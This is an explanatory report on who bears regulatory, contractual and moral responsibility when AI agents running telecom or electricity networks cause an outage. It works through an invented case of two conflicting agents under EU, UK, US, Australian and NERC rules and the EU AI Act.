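# Who is responsible when an AI agent's decision causes an outage in a regulated network

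## What AI agents do in regulated networks, and what "responsible" can mean

Companies that run telephone, electricity and cloud networks have long used software to change network settings. Since 2025, some have also given this work to AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions towards a goal and carries them out, here on a live network. When a change goes wrong and cuts people off, the operator (the company that runs the network and holds the licence) faces a regulator, its customers and perhaps people who came to harm. Several other companies may have supplied the software that made the change. Who is responsible depends on contracts, sector rules and general law, most of it older than AI agents. No regulator or court appears to have ruled yet on an outage that an AI agent caused.

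A regulated network is one whose operator has legal duties on availability, security or emergency access that a regulator enforces. This report mainly covers mobile networks, followed by electricity grids. In Finland, telecoms operators report significant failures to the regulator, Traficom, which grades them A, B or C. According to Traficom's *Significant performance incidents in communications networks and services*, the grade depends on the service affected, the size of the area and the number of users. The grade is the same whether a storm, an engineer or software caused the failure.

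### How an agent works in a network

*Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), from the mobile operators' alliance NGMN, is the fullest description by operators of what these agents do. An agent takes in alarms, measurements, fault tickets, and the network's layout and current settings. A person gives it an "intent", such as keeping delay at 15 milliseconds, and the agent turns this into short-lived goals that shift as conditions change. It plans steps towards these goals and calls tools, which can be scripts, the controllers that run one part of the network, or a digital twin (a simulated copy for trying out changes). Then it alters the live settings and checks the result. Language models often do the reasoning, while older, more predictable software carries out the commands.

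Agents can also assign work to each other. In one NGMN example, a customer's fault ticket goes to a supervising agent, which passes it to an agent for the radio network (the masts and their equipment). That agent diagnoses a fault in its own domain, but with limited confidence, so the supervisor also queries the agent for the core network, where traffic from all the masts comes together. If the two agents propose conflicting repairs, the supervisor resolves the conflict.

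Deutsche Telekom already uses a simpler agent in Germany, RAN Guardian, which runs on Google's Gemini models and monitors the radio network during large public events. In the month after its November 2025 launch, it triggered more than 100 corrective actions on its own at Christmas markets, according to Geelen in the company press release *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*. During the February carnival season, it checked 611 mobile sites in advance and adjusted the five that reached peak load. These are the company's own figures, and the release does not mention any action that went wrong.

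With fixed-rule automation, by contrast, engineers write the rule, the trigger and the sequence of steps beforehand, and the software repeats them. NGMN notes that when a problem falls outside the rules, staff must reassess the situation and change the workflow or write a new script. Such software can still act on a large scale. T-Mobile's Self-Organizing Network, a type of automation that predates AI agents, made more than 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AT&T, T-Mobile Expand AI Network Tasks* (2026).

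If a fixed rule causes an outage, investigators can look for the rule and for whoever wrote or approved it. But an agent may have put together a sequence of steps that no person wrote down. An outage caused by an agent is therefore a different kind of case from one caused by older automation, and both differ from an engineer's mistake, even when customers notice the same thing.

### How much operators let agents decide

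The telecoms industry measures this on a scale from TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers. TM Forum's *Autonomous Networks* (2019) set out six levels and marked whether people or systems do the work at each one. The descriptions below follow the wording in TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024), and the last two columns come from the 2019 scheme. A "closed loop" is a cycle in which software measures, acts and measures again.

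| Autonomy level | What the system does | Who decides on an action | Who sets the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Helps with monitoring only | People | People |
| 1, assisted | Runs a repetitive sub-task that people configured | People | People |
| 2, partial | Runs closed loops for specific units under fixed rules | People | People |
| 3, conditional | Senses changes and adjusts itself in certain domains, under policies that people can reprogram | People and systems | People |
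| 4, high | Decides across domains, using prediction and continuous learning | Systems | People and systems |
| 5, full | Runs closed loops across all services and domains for their whole life | Systems | Systems |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most for responsibility, because the system takes over the decision on each action. The levels don't reliably indicate what kind of software is running, though. In 2019 TM Forum described Level 2 as closed loops based on an AI model, but by 2024 the same level meant fixed rules.

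An autonomy level also applies to a specific task, and only loosely to a company. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) gives the example of NBN Co in Australia, which earned a Level 4 validation for the single task of keeping its fixed wireless service working when the weather bends radio signals. The agent finds the cause, makes the repair and reverses it if necessary, with no person involved "in the standard operational flow". That description doesn't cover what happens outside the standard flow. By June 2026, TM Forum had awarded 40 Level 4 validations to 17 operators.

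Across whole networks, NGMN puts most operators at Level 2 or 3, but other estimates are lower. IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks* reports an average of 1.9, with 6% of operators at Level 4. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* cites a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, in which 21% placed their company at Level 3 or above, and an Accenture study that put 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1. Much of this data comes from companies grading themselves, and TM Forum has found its scoring tool too subjective. The safest reading is that people still share in most decisions, while a few narrow tasks run without them.

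Energy saving is one of those tasks. Bain & Company's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* reports an average self-assessed score of 3.9 for energy efficiency, but 1.9 for managing changes to network equipment and configuration. That gap is a little odd, since putting equipment to sleep to save energy is a change to the network.

Operators keep people involved where they think the stakes are high. Tomás (2026) reported in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* that the company is extending its agents across the network while "retaining human approval for critical changes". Other changes can go ahead under a standing approval, which permits a whole class of actions in advance. Whether a person approves a particular change then depends on whether it counts as critical. Most engineers would consider putting a spare machine to sleep at two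 in the morning routine, for example.

### The case for automation

Operators have good reasons to accept the risk. The Finnish operator Elisa says it has cut incidents by 83% over fifteen years, while data volumes grew more than twentyfold and spending stayed flat. Abir Hossain, its vice-president for technology strategy and operations, gave the figure at an industry conference, and the trade publication TelcoTitans reported it. Elisa now aims to eliminate customer-facing network incidents by 2030.

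It is unclear how much of this fall is due to AI agents. The headline of Tomás (2026), *Elisa says AI automation has cut network incidents by over 80%*, credits "AI automation", but the fifteen-year period began in about 2011, long before agents could run on large language models. *The game changer*, an account by the equipment supplier Nokia, gives a 73% fall in incidents affecting customers in the decade after Elisa's automated operations centre started work. The two figures may count different things, but together they suggest that older automation caused most of the fall. They therefore support automating a network but provide little evidence about agents. A count of incidents also leaves out their size, so an operator could have far fewer outages and still have a very bad one.

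### The example outage

Suppose a mobile operator runs two agents. One comes from supplier A and saves energy by putting idle equipment to sleep. The other comes from supplier B, runs on a model that a third company trained, and chooses traffic routes.

At 02:10 the energy-saving agent puts a backup gateway to sleep. (A gateway is equipment that passes users' traffic between the mobile network and other networks.) At 02:30 the routing agent moves traffic to that gateway. As a result, 60,000 mobile users lose service for 95 minutes, a total of 5.7 million user-minutes (users affected multiplied by minutes lost). Twelve emergency calls fail, and the delay injures one caller. Both agents are acting under standing approvals, and nothing checks one agent's actions against the other's.

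This case is invented, but the conflict in it is plausible. NGMN's account of radio optimisation includes a clash with network-wide energy management, which a supervising agent has to resolve. The operator in this example has no supervising agent.

### Five questions in one

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least five things here: what caused the outage, who answers to the regulator, who pays, which individual is accountable, and who must fix it. People who disagree about responsibility are often answering different questions.

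Cause is a matter of fact, and the outage in the example has more than one possible cause. The sleeping gateway harmed nobody for twenty minutes, and moving traffic to an active gateway would have been harmless too. Users were cut off only because both actions happened with no check between them. An engineer might name the missing check as the cause, while supplier A's lawyer would name the 02:30 decision.

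Whoever owes the legal duty answers to the regulator, and this is usually the operator. Operators seem to accept this responsibility. NGMN, their industry body, writes that they "are accountable for all actions initiated by agents", with no exception for agents that a supplier built. Its document has no legal force, and a regulator would look to the licence and the statute. But an operator would find it awkward to blame its agent after its own industry body had published that sentence.

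Who pays is decided by different rules, mainly contract law and liability for injury. The operator might owe credits to its customers and damages to the injured caller, then try to recover the money from supplier A, supplier B or an insurer. A supplier could end up bearing much of the loss without ever dealing with the telecoms regulator, or the operator could bear much of it because the supply contract caps what the supplier owes.

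Responsibility could also fall on an individual, such as the manager who signed the standing approvals, the engineer on the night shift or a director with formal charge of the network. None of them chose to put that gateway to sleep at 02:10, and the manager may have signed months earlier. A company can owe a fine or damages even if no single employee deserves blame, so holding the company responsible does not settle whether any of its staff are.

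The operator has the duty to keep the service running, but it may be unable to prevent another outage like this one. Its engineers can wake the gateway and move the traffic back. Changing how the routing agent makes decisions may require supplier B, and only the developer of the underlying model may be able to correct a flaw in it.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone is properly responsible in a case like this. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the traditional view that a machine's manufacturer or operator is responsible for what follows from its operation. Matthias argued that it is wrong to hold them morally responsible or liable for what a learning machine does, because they cannot, even in principle, predict its behaviour. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with a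 gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the less people can directly control or intervene in what a technology does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

The argument is strong when applied to blame. It would be harsh to blame the night-shift engineer for a decision that a model made in seconds and that nobody asked the engineer to review.

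The main reply is that law often assigns responsibility by role, regardless of who controlled each act. An employer, for example, can owe damages for an employee's careless driving on the job. Likewise, a licensed operator has taken on the duty to keep service running before any agent acts, and it chose to let agents make changes. On this view, the operator answers to the regulator for the outage even if the 02:30 decision was entirely unpredictable. The reply seems right about who answers to the regulator.

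It works less well under some legal rules, such as negligence, that depend on what a careful company would have foreseen, because Matthias's point about prediction applies there. Even so, these rules don't necessarily require the exact act to have been foreseeable. Nobody could have known that the routing agent would pick that gateway at 02:30, but it is much easier to predict that an energy-saving agent and a routing agent might work against each other. After NGMN's publication in August 2026, an operator would struggle to call such a conflict a surprise.

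The answer also depends on whether the law has defined a role for each party. The operator has one through its licence, and suppliers A and B have contracts with the operator. The company that trained the model may have no contract with the operator, and it is much less clear whether it owes anyone a duty over the outage.

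## Identifying who owes the duty to keep the network running

The operator almost always owes the regulatory duty to keep a network running, and still owes it when a supplier or an AI agent does the work. This is because the laws attach duties to a status, such as providing a public network, or to a function, such as operating a transmission grid, and buying software changes neither. Electricity is a partial exception, since a company can take over another's duties, but only if it registers itself with the reliability body.

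Responsibility also depends on whether the rule requires a result, such as every emergency call getting through, or reasonable measures to prevent a failure. An operator that tested and supervised its agent well has a full defence only if the rule requires reasonable measures.

### The European Union

The EU's main rule on network failures is the NIS2 Directive of 2022, which member states apply through their own laws. Although NIS2 is a cybersecurity law, it covers more than attacks. It defines an "incident" as any event that compromises the availability of services or data, among other things, and it requires an "all-hazards approach". The definition therefore includes cases where an operator's own software, rather than a hacker, puts the wrong gateway to sleep.

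NIS2 applies to every provider of a public communications network or service, whatever its size. Medium-sized and larger providers are "essential entities". Smaller ones are generally "important entities", which face lower maximum fines. An entity must be "a natural or legal person" that can hold rights and obligations in its own name. An AI agent is neither kind of person, so it cannot owe the duty.

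Article 21 requires the provider to take "appropriate and proportionate technical, operational and organisational measures" to manage risks to its systems and limit the effect of incidents on users. The measures must include business continuity, supply-chain security, secure purchasing and maintenance of systems, and a way to check that the measures work. What counts as proportionate depends on the state of the art, the cost, the provider's size and exposure, and how likely and severe an incident would be. Whether a provider has breached Article 21 depends on the measures it took, not on whether an outage occurred.

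NIS2 addresses outsourcing most plainly in recital 83, which states that the duties apply whether companies maintain their systems "internally or outsource the maintenance thereof". A recital explains a law and is not binding, but Article 21 supports the same conclusion. It covers the systems that providers "use for their operations", with no condition about who owns or runs them, so it includes a routing agent rented from a supplier.

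Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks that buy in technology services "at all times, remain fully responsible" for meeting their obligations. NIS2 has no sentence quite as clear for telecoms operators, though regulators seem unlikely to read the directive differently.

The duty also covers how operators choose and monitor suppliers. Operators must consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier, including how it develops its software. The company that trained an agent's model is often not a direct supplier, because the operator bought the agent from another company. Recital 85 of NIS2 suggests only that operators "could consider" risks from other levels of the supply chain. An operator that never asked which model its routing agent runs on may therefore have met the wording of the supplier rule, but it would still have to show that it managed the risk the agent posed to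 the network.

Some suppliers have their own NIS2 duties, which do not replace the operator's. They include medium-sized and larger cloud and data-centre companies, and managed service providers, which NIS2 defines as companies that help to install, manage, operate or maintain other people's networks or systems. The definition covers remote work and "active administration". A supplier that runs a routing agent for the operator as a continuing service probably meets it, but one that sells the software and leaves the operator to run it probably doesn't, unless it also provides maintenance. NIS2 does not list model training as a covered activity, although a model developer that also sells cloud computing would have duties for its cloud.

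#### Emergency calls and the proposed Digital Networks Act

Emergency calls have a stricter rule. Article 108 of the European Electronic Communications Code, the EU's general telecoms law of 2018, requires voice service providers to take "all necessary measures" to ensure uninterrupted access to emergency services. This is still a duty to take measures, but the article doesn't mention cost or proportionality. An operator that skipped a safeguard because it was expensive would therefore have a weaker excuse under Article 108 than under NIS2.

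In January 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the code with a Digital Networks Act, which would apply directly in every member state. It was still a proposal in June 2026. According to *What is the Digital Networks Act?*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), the proposal largely keeps the existing duties on access to the emergency number 112 while clarifying and strengthening them.

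Article 5(2) of the proposed Digital Networks Act would require providers to take "all necessary measures" to keep emergency communications uninterrupted during "natural or man-made disruptions, crises or force majeure" that may harm the population (Riigikantselei [Estonia's Government Office], *Digivõrkude õigusakt*, 2026). An AI agent's mistake is man-made, so this wording could cover it. However, the summary in the European Parliament's document *Digital Networks Act* describes these duties as meant for "situations of major crisis", and a 95-minute regional outage may fall short of that.

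Article 5(3) looks more useful. It would require providers introducing new technologies to take all necessary preparatory steps, including "testing and validation of solutions", to keep emergency calls available. The Commission seems to have had other changes in mind, such as moving customers to newer kinds of network. In a letter to EENA, the Commission's executive vice-president Virkkunen (2026) presented the provision as an answer to the risks of "technological migration" and mentioned end-to-end testing. But the article's wording is not limited to migration, so if it became law unchanged, a regulator could reasonably ask an operator whether it had tested emergency calls before letting an agent choose traffic routes.

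The proposal places these duties on network and service providers and on the centres that answer emergency calls. Its explanatory memorandum says the proposal "does not seek to regulate cloud services". Providers would also have to comply with the resilience and cybersecurity rules as a condition of the general authorisation under which they operate. That condition would not apply to a supplier that needs no authorisation.

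### The United Kingdom

British law defines the problem even more broadly. Under section 105A of the *Communications Act 2003*, "anything that compromises the availability, performance or functionality of the network or service" is a "security compromise", even if there is no attacker or unauthorised access. The exceptions cover matters such as police work and national security, but not automated decisions or honest mistakes.

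The duty falls on the provider of a public network or a public service, which can be different companies. A virtual operator sells mobile service under its own brand over someone else's network, so an outage on the host network may involve two duty-holders, each responsible for its own measures. The act expressly covers a compromise in one network or service that causes a compromise in another.

Four sections divide up the work:

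- Section 105A requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to identify and reduce the risk of compromises and to prepare for them.
- Section 105B lets the government specify particular measures in regulations.
- Section 105C applies once a compromise has happened, and requires appropriate and proportionate measures to prevent harm from it and to repair or limit any damage to the service.
- Section 105D lets the government specify measures for that stage too.

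The split means an operator could prepare well and still breach section 105C by responding badly. It would be a separate failure, for example, if an agent cut users off at 02:30 and nobody on the night shift knew how to override it.

Regulation 7 of *The Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022* requires providers to identify and reduce the risk of compromises that result from "things done or omitted by third party suppliers". A supplier's mistake is therefore one of the risks that the operator has a duty to manage, and blaming the supplier is not a sufficient defence by itself. The operator would have to show what it did about the risk beforehand.

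The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026) states that providers "retain responsibility and accountability for management and oversight when third parties are involved". This sentence concerns the management plane, the part of a network through which staff and software configure everything else. The same passage covers automated management systems, so it describes where an AI agent would work. The code also applies to parts of a live network that managed-service companies run.

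The July 2026 version of the code describes automation as "likely" to be a security critical function, meaning one that can materially affect the whole network or a large part of it. It also describes automation as likely to be a network oversight function, which controls other critical functions and needs closer monitoring, including real-time monitoring of changes. An operator that classified its energy-saving agent as a minor efficiency tool would have trouble reconciling that with the code.

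Regulation 8 requires providers to change critical functions "through automated functions where possible". But it also requires one authorised person to propose any "significant or manual" change and another to approve it before it happens. An agent's change isn't manual, so this second requirement applies only if the change is significant, as rerouting tens of thousands of users surely is. An agent cannot fill either role because it is not a person. It is unclear whether a standing approval, signed months earlier, counts as approving the particular change.

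The code is guidance, and breaching it does not by itself make a provider liable. But the courts and Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, must take relevant parts of it into account, and Ofcom can require a provider to explain why it has departed from the code. The government expects providers with relevant turnover of £50 million or more to follow it. Where the regulations tell providers to "reduce" a risk, the department expects them to reduce it "as far as possible", a definition that makes the duty stricter than "proportionate" suggests.

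Ofcom's General Conditions, which every telecoms provider must follow, also require voice providers to take "all necessary measures" to ensure uninterrupted access to the emergency services. This duty is much like the EU's.

Running part of an operator's network does not make a managed-service company a public provider, so sections 105A to 105D don't usually bind it directly. The operator has to impose the standards by contract. Cloud companies have separate duties under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, is meant to bring many managed service providers under direct regulation too.

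### The United States and Australia

US federal telecoms rules focus on emergency (911) calls and do not generally require carriers to keep mobile service running. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires mobile carriers to transmit all 911 calls to the centres that answer them. On its face, a carrier whose AI agent blocked those calls would breach this rule even if its testing was sound, though the FCC could consider the testing when deciding how to respond.

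A separate FCC reliability rule, section 9.19, requires "reasonable measures" to provide reliable 911 service. It covers backup power, separate physical routes for circuits and resilient monitoring. The rule applies to companies that deliver 911 calls or caller locations directly to the answering centres, or that run the telephone exchanges serving those centres. A specialist supplier that routes 911 calls to the centres therefore owes the duty itself, while a mobile carrier that only originates calls for another company to deliver does not. In March 2025, the FCC proposed revising the rule for newer, internet-based 911 networks.

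The provision on outsourcing, section 217 of the Communications Act of 1934, is much older than either rule. It treats the acts and failures of any "agent, or other person acting for" a common carrier, within the scope of their employment, as "in every case" the carrier's own. Congress meant human agents and companies, so a supplier that operates software on a carrier's behalf fits fairly naturally. Section 217 isn't needed when the carrier runs the software itself, because the carrier is then acting through its own equipment.

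Australia also defines the duty by its result. The Emergency Call Service Determination, made by the communications regulator ACMA, requires carriers and the companies that sell phone services to give customers access to the emergency number, Triple Zero. In September 2025 a firewall upgrade at the operator Optus stopped hundreds of these calls, and authorities linked several deaths to the failure. No AI agent is known to have been involved. Parliament responded by giving a new Triple Zero Custodian legal powers to oversee the whole emergency-call system. The companies still have the duty to carry the calls, and a contractor that runs a carrier's software does not become a carrier by doing so.

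### Electricity

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, under the supervision of the US energy regulator, FERC. It registers companies by function, not simply by ownership, and each standard lists the functions it applies to. A transmission operator runs part of the high-voltage network, a balancing authority keeps supply and demand equal in its area, and a generator operator runs power stations. One company may hold several registrations, so identifying who owed the duty means finding out which function failed and which company is registered for it.

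This makes the effect of outsourcing more complicated than in telecoms. NERC's rules let companies divide duties by written agreement, or let one company register on behalf of others, as long as the company taking on a duty is registered for it. A utility that merely hires a contractor keeps the duty. But a contractor that operates wind farms from its own control room may have to register as their generator operator, and would then owe duties directly.

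An AI supplier could conceivably become an operator too. If its staff and software decided how a power station ran while the owner watched, NERC might ask whether the supplier had taken on that role. Selling an agent that the utility's own staff direct should not raise that question.

The grid also has a staffing rule with no close match in telecoms. Under NERC's standard PER-003, reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators must staff their real-time operating positions with certified system operators. NERC's glossary defines a system operator as "an individual" at a control centre who operates the grid or directs its operation in real time. Operators must pass an exam to be certified and then keep up their training. An AI agent could not hold the certificate even if it passed the exam, because it is not an individual.

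The rule doesn't ban automation. For decades, control software has adjusted generator output every few seconds without anyone approving each adjustment, while certified staff supervised it. An agent that carries out a certified operator's instruction, or works within limits the operator can override, looks like an extension of this practice.

An agent that issues instructions is harder to fit into NERC's rules. NERC defines an "operating instruction" as a command by operating personnel to change or preserve the state of part of the grid, which excludes a discussion of options. An agent's recommendation is therefore not binding by itself, and becomes an instruction only when a certified operator gives it. If an agent sent commands to other companies by itself, the recipients could doubt whether they had to obey. If it replaced the certified operator, the company would breach the staffing rule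 even if no outage occurred.

Many arrangements fall between these cases. An operator who accepts every recommendation within two seconds is certified and present but hardly directs anything. Neither NERC nor FERC appears to have ruled on how much a certified operator must decide. Until one does, the transmission operator or balancing authority bears the risk of misjudging the requirement.

### When good governance is a defence

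The rules differ in what they require and in how much a breach can cost. Each member state must set its maximum penalty at or above the NIS2 figures below, which come from EUR-Lex.

| Rule | What the duty-holder must do | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2, Article 21 | Take appropriate and proportionate measures | Essential entities: at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Important entities: at least €7 million or 1.4% |
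| UK: sections 105A to 105D | Take appropriate and proportionate measures, and any that regulations specify | 10% of relevant turnover, or £100,000 a day for a continuing breach |
| US: FCC rules on 911 | Transmit all 911 calls (mobile carriers); take reasonable measures (companies serving answering centres) | For common carriers, about $251,000 per violation or per day, up to about $2.5 million for a continuing violation (2025) |
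| Australia: Emergency Call Service Determination | Give customers access to Triple Zero | At least A$10 million per contravention |
| US: NERC standards | Carry out the specific tasks in each standard | About $1.58 million per violation per day (2025) |

Where the law requires an operator to take measures, governing the agent well can be a complete defence. The operator would need to show that it had assessed the risk, tested the agent, limited what the agent could change and prepared a way to restore service. Regulators could not easily treat the use of an agent as a fault in itself, because British regulations favour automated changes where possible and a recital to NIS2 encourages companies to adopt AI that improves their security.

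Under a duty to manage risk, an operator that knows it cannot predict what its agent will do has more reason to restrict the agent and to plan for its mistakes. An operator that borrows Matthias's argument and says that nobody could have predicted the agent's decision therefore tends to weaken its own case.

The standard also rises over time because NIS2 ties it to the state of the art. A check between agents may have been an unusual precaution in 2025, but as more operators install one, not having one will be harder to defend.

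Where the law requires a result, good governance can only reduce the consequences of failing to achieve it. It can also reduce them under NIS2 once a regulator has found a breach. Authorities must then consider any negligence or intent, the number of users affected, the steps the company took to limit the damage and how far it cooperated.

### The duty-holder in the example outage

In the example outage, the mobile operator has the duty to keep the network running under the EU, British, American and Australian rules, because it provides the network and the service. Supplier A, which sold the energy-saving agent, owes the telecoms regulator no such duty if the operator runs the software itself. Supplier B may have its own NIS2 duties if it manages the routing agent as a service. The model's developer has no duty under these telecoms rules just because it trained the model.

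Whether the operator breached its duty is harder to decide in Europe than in the United States or Australia, where the rules require a result and twelve failed emergency calls would be difficult to excuse. In the EU and the UK, the operator could try to show that its measures were proportionate. The missing check between the two agents would weaken that defence, because the operators' alliance NGMN had already described this kind of conflict and a supervising agent to resolve it. The operator gave both agents standing approvals and let them work on the same network, so the regulator would question the operator first about the missing check.

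## Checking whether AI-specific law applies to the agent

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds duties that depend on the AI system itself. The heaviest duties apply only to systems it classes as "high-risk", and they don't start until 2 December 2027. Most agents that tune or repair a telecoms network probably fall outside that class. The main uncertainty is whether it includes agents whose mistakes could stop emergency calls.

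The act covers only software that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. An agent built on a language model meets that description. Fixed-rule automation usually doesn't, so the act normally doesn't apply to an outage it causes.

### Which networks count

Annex III of the act lists high-risk uses. Point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

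The fullest explanation of these words is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026. Under the draft, critical digital infrastructure includes public communications networks and services, cloud computing, data centres and internet exchange points. Mobile networks fall within this list, but a member state must also have identified the company that runs the network as a "critical entity" under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law on protecting essential services. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at one operator but not at another.

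This is awkward for suppliers, who must classify an agent before they sell it but may not know which customers are critical entities. The Commission says that a supplier can build to the high-risk standard anyway, and that a critical entity can require compliance in its contract without revealing its status. An operator that knows it is a critical entity but never asks for compliance will find it harder to blame the supplier later.

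### What makes an agent a safety component

An agent is a safety component if it has a "safety function", meaning that its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. It is also a safety component, whatever its purpose, if its failure or malfunction endangers them.

The European Commission illustrates the difference with a household gas appliance. An AI system that makes the flame burn more efficiently has no safety purpose, but it still counts as a safety component if a fault in it could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide. Purely financial loss, inconvenience and minor service degradation don't count as danger.

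That explanation comes from the draft's chapter on products. The chapter on infrastructure is much stricter about what qualifies. There, the question is whether the system "directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure", and it must do so in one of six ways:

- detecting dangerous situations
- detecting a need for maintenance
- preventing physical harm
- limiting that harm
- reducing its consequences
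- controlling or supervising another safety system

The draft excludes systems that only inform, support, organise or optimise, and systems used solely for cybersecurity. It also matters whether a backup system could prevent the harm.

*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls this a "narrow gateway" because the agent's purpose, the sector and the operator's critical-entity status must all qualify. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, also reads the draft as requiring that the system directly protect physical integrity. The act has a separate exemption for systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but McCann FitzGerald expects it to matter little here, because a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than that.

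The draft may be narrower than the law it explains. Under the draft, an infrastructure system qualifies "only if" it performs one of the six safety functions, which leaves out systems that qualify because their failure is dangerous. The act's definition makes no such exception for infrastructure. Recital 55 of the act describes safety components as protecting the physical integrity of infrastructure or "the health and safety of persons and property", so harm to people seems to count even if no equipment is damaged.

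The case against the draft became stronger in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the act. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, service efficiency or automation, but Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety". Both paragraphs apply to the whole act, including its infrastructure rules.

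Annex III covers systems "intended to be used" as safety components. Article 6(1), the rule on products, uses the same phrase, and there the Commission accepts that a system qualifies if its failure would be dangerous. The phrase should probably mean the same for a telephone network as for a gas boiler, which would weaken any reply from the Commission that nobody intends a traffic optimiser to protect people. The Commission's better argument is that recital 55 is concerned with danger to life and health "at large scale", which a short regional outage may not cause.

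The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. The law firm Arendt says consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have been published by early December, so an operator classifying an agent now has to work from a draft that predates the amendment.

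### Four agents compared

| Agent | High-risk under the draft? | Reason | How uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-alarm controller in a data centre | Yes, if a critical entity uses it | It directly protects people and the building | Hardly at all |
| Radio energy saver | No | It optimises the network | Slightly, and more so if it can switch off the only coverage in an area |
| Traffic-routing agent | Probably not | It affects whether service is available, not the network's physical integrity | Very, because its failure can block emergency calls |
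| Emergency-call routing agent | No if it only carries calls; yes if it assesses their urgency | A separate entry in Annex III covers the assessment of emergency calls | Somewhat, if it ranks calls without assessing what callers say |

The fire-alarm controller is the Commission's example. The draft also lists systems that "optimise the network" or predict its load as outside the high-risk class. This exclusion covers most of what an energy saver does.

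The routing agent is harder to classify. The draft exempts a "mere conduit" that passively carries traffic without deciding on its content or destination. An agent that chooses routes is hardly passive, so its supplier would do better to rely on the exclusion for optimisation. However, in one of its road-traffic examples, the Commission classes a traffic-control system as high-risk partly because a malfunction could obstruct ambulances. A routing agent's failure could prevent someone from calling an ambulance at all, which supports classing the agent as high-risk too.

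Point 5(d) of Annex III separately covers AI that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities. It applies even if the AI is not a safety component and no critical entity is involved. According to the European Commission, the entry excludes a system that merely conveys emergency calls, because it is "not inherently responsible for triggering harmful outcomes". The entry does cover a system that analyses waiting calls and flags the life-threatening ones, even if a person decides which to answer first. The Commission's draft doesn't address an agent that chooses which emergency calls to connect first when the network is congested.

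#### Electricity agents

Agents on the electricity grid may be more likely to qualify as high-risk. *Critical Infrastructure*, a page on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, classes a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns. The page excludes another anomaly detector because a human operator checks its findings, but the two cases are difficult to distinguish.

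The page also excludes a system that warns the control centre of a coming outage, because the system doesn't act by itself and a false warning creates no outage. Neither reason would apply to an agent that switches loads itself. This suggests that a higher autonomy level brings an agent closer to high-risk status, although the draft guidelines state that human involvement doesn't affect whether a use falls within Annex III.

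#### Marketing, linked agents and radio equipment

A supplier's marketing can affect whether an agent is classified as high-risk. If its documents present the agent as suitable for almost any task and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't exclude uses that the sales examples promote. A supplier also can't avoid the rules by dividing a high-risk task among several agents, because the Commission's draft treats linked agents as one system when they serve a high-risk purpose together.

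An agent can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as radio equipment, and that product needs an outside safety assessment. The 2026 amendment narrows this rule for telecoms by disregarding assessments required solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

### What high-risk status requires

The AI Act divides duties between a "provider" and a "deployer". The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. An operator that buys an agent is normally its deployer, while one that builds its own agent on another company's model is both provider and deployer. The company that trained the model has separate duties if the model is general-purpose, but training the model doesn't by itself make that company the agent's provider.

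The provider of a high-risk agent must identify and reduce the agent's risks throughout its life, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must build in automatic logging and design the agent so that people can understand, override and stop it. After the sale, it must keep collecting and analysing evidence of how the agent performs. The law firm Steptoe notes that the 2026 amendment made the format of the plan for this monitoring more flexible but kept the duty.

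The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, and retain the logs it controls. It must also monitor the agent. If the deployer has reason to think the agent presents a risk to health or safety, it must suspend use and tell the provider. These duties don't require a person to approve each action. A standing approval could be compatible with them, but only if someone can notice a problem and intervene in time.

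Breaking these rules can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The operator's duties under telecoms or electricity law still apply.

#### When an operator becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market
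- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

A modification is "substantial" if the provider didn't plan for it in its original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Changing the hours in which an energy-saving agent may act would probably not make the operator a provider. Adapting the agent to shut down overheating equipment before it catches fire could make the operator a provider, because the agent would then have a safety purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these cases.

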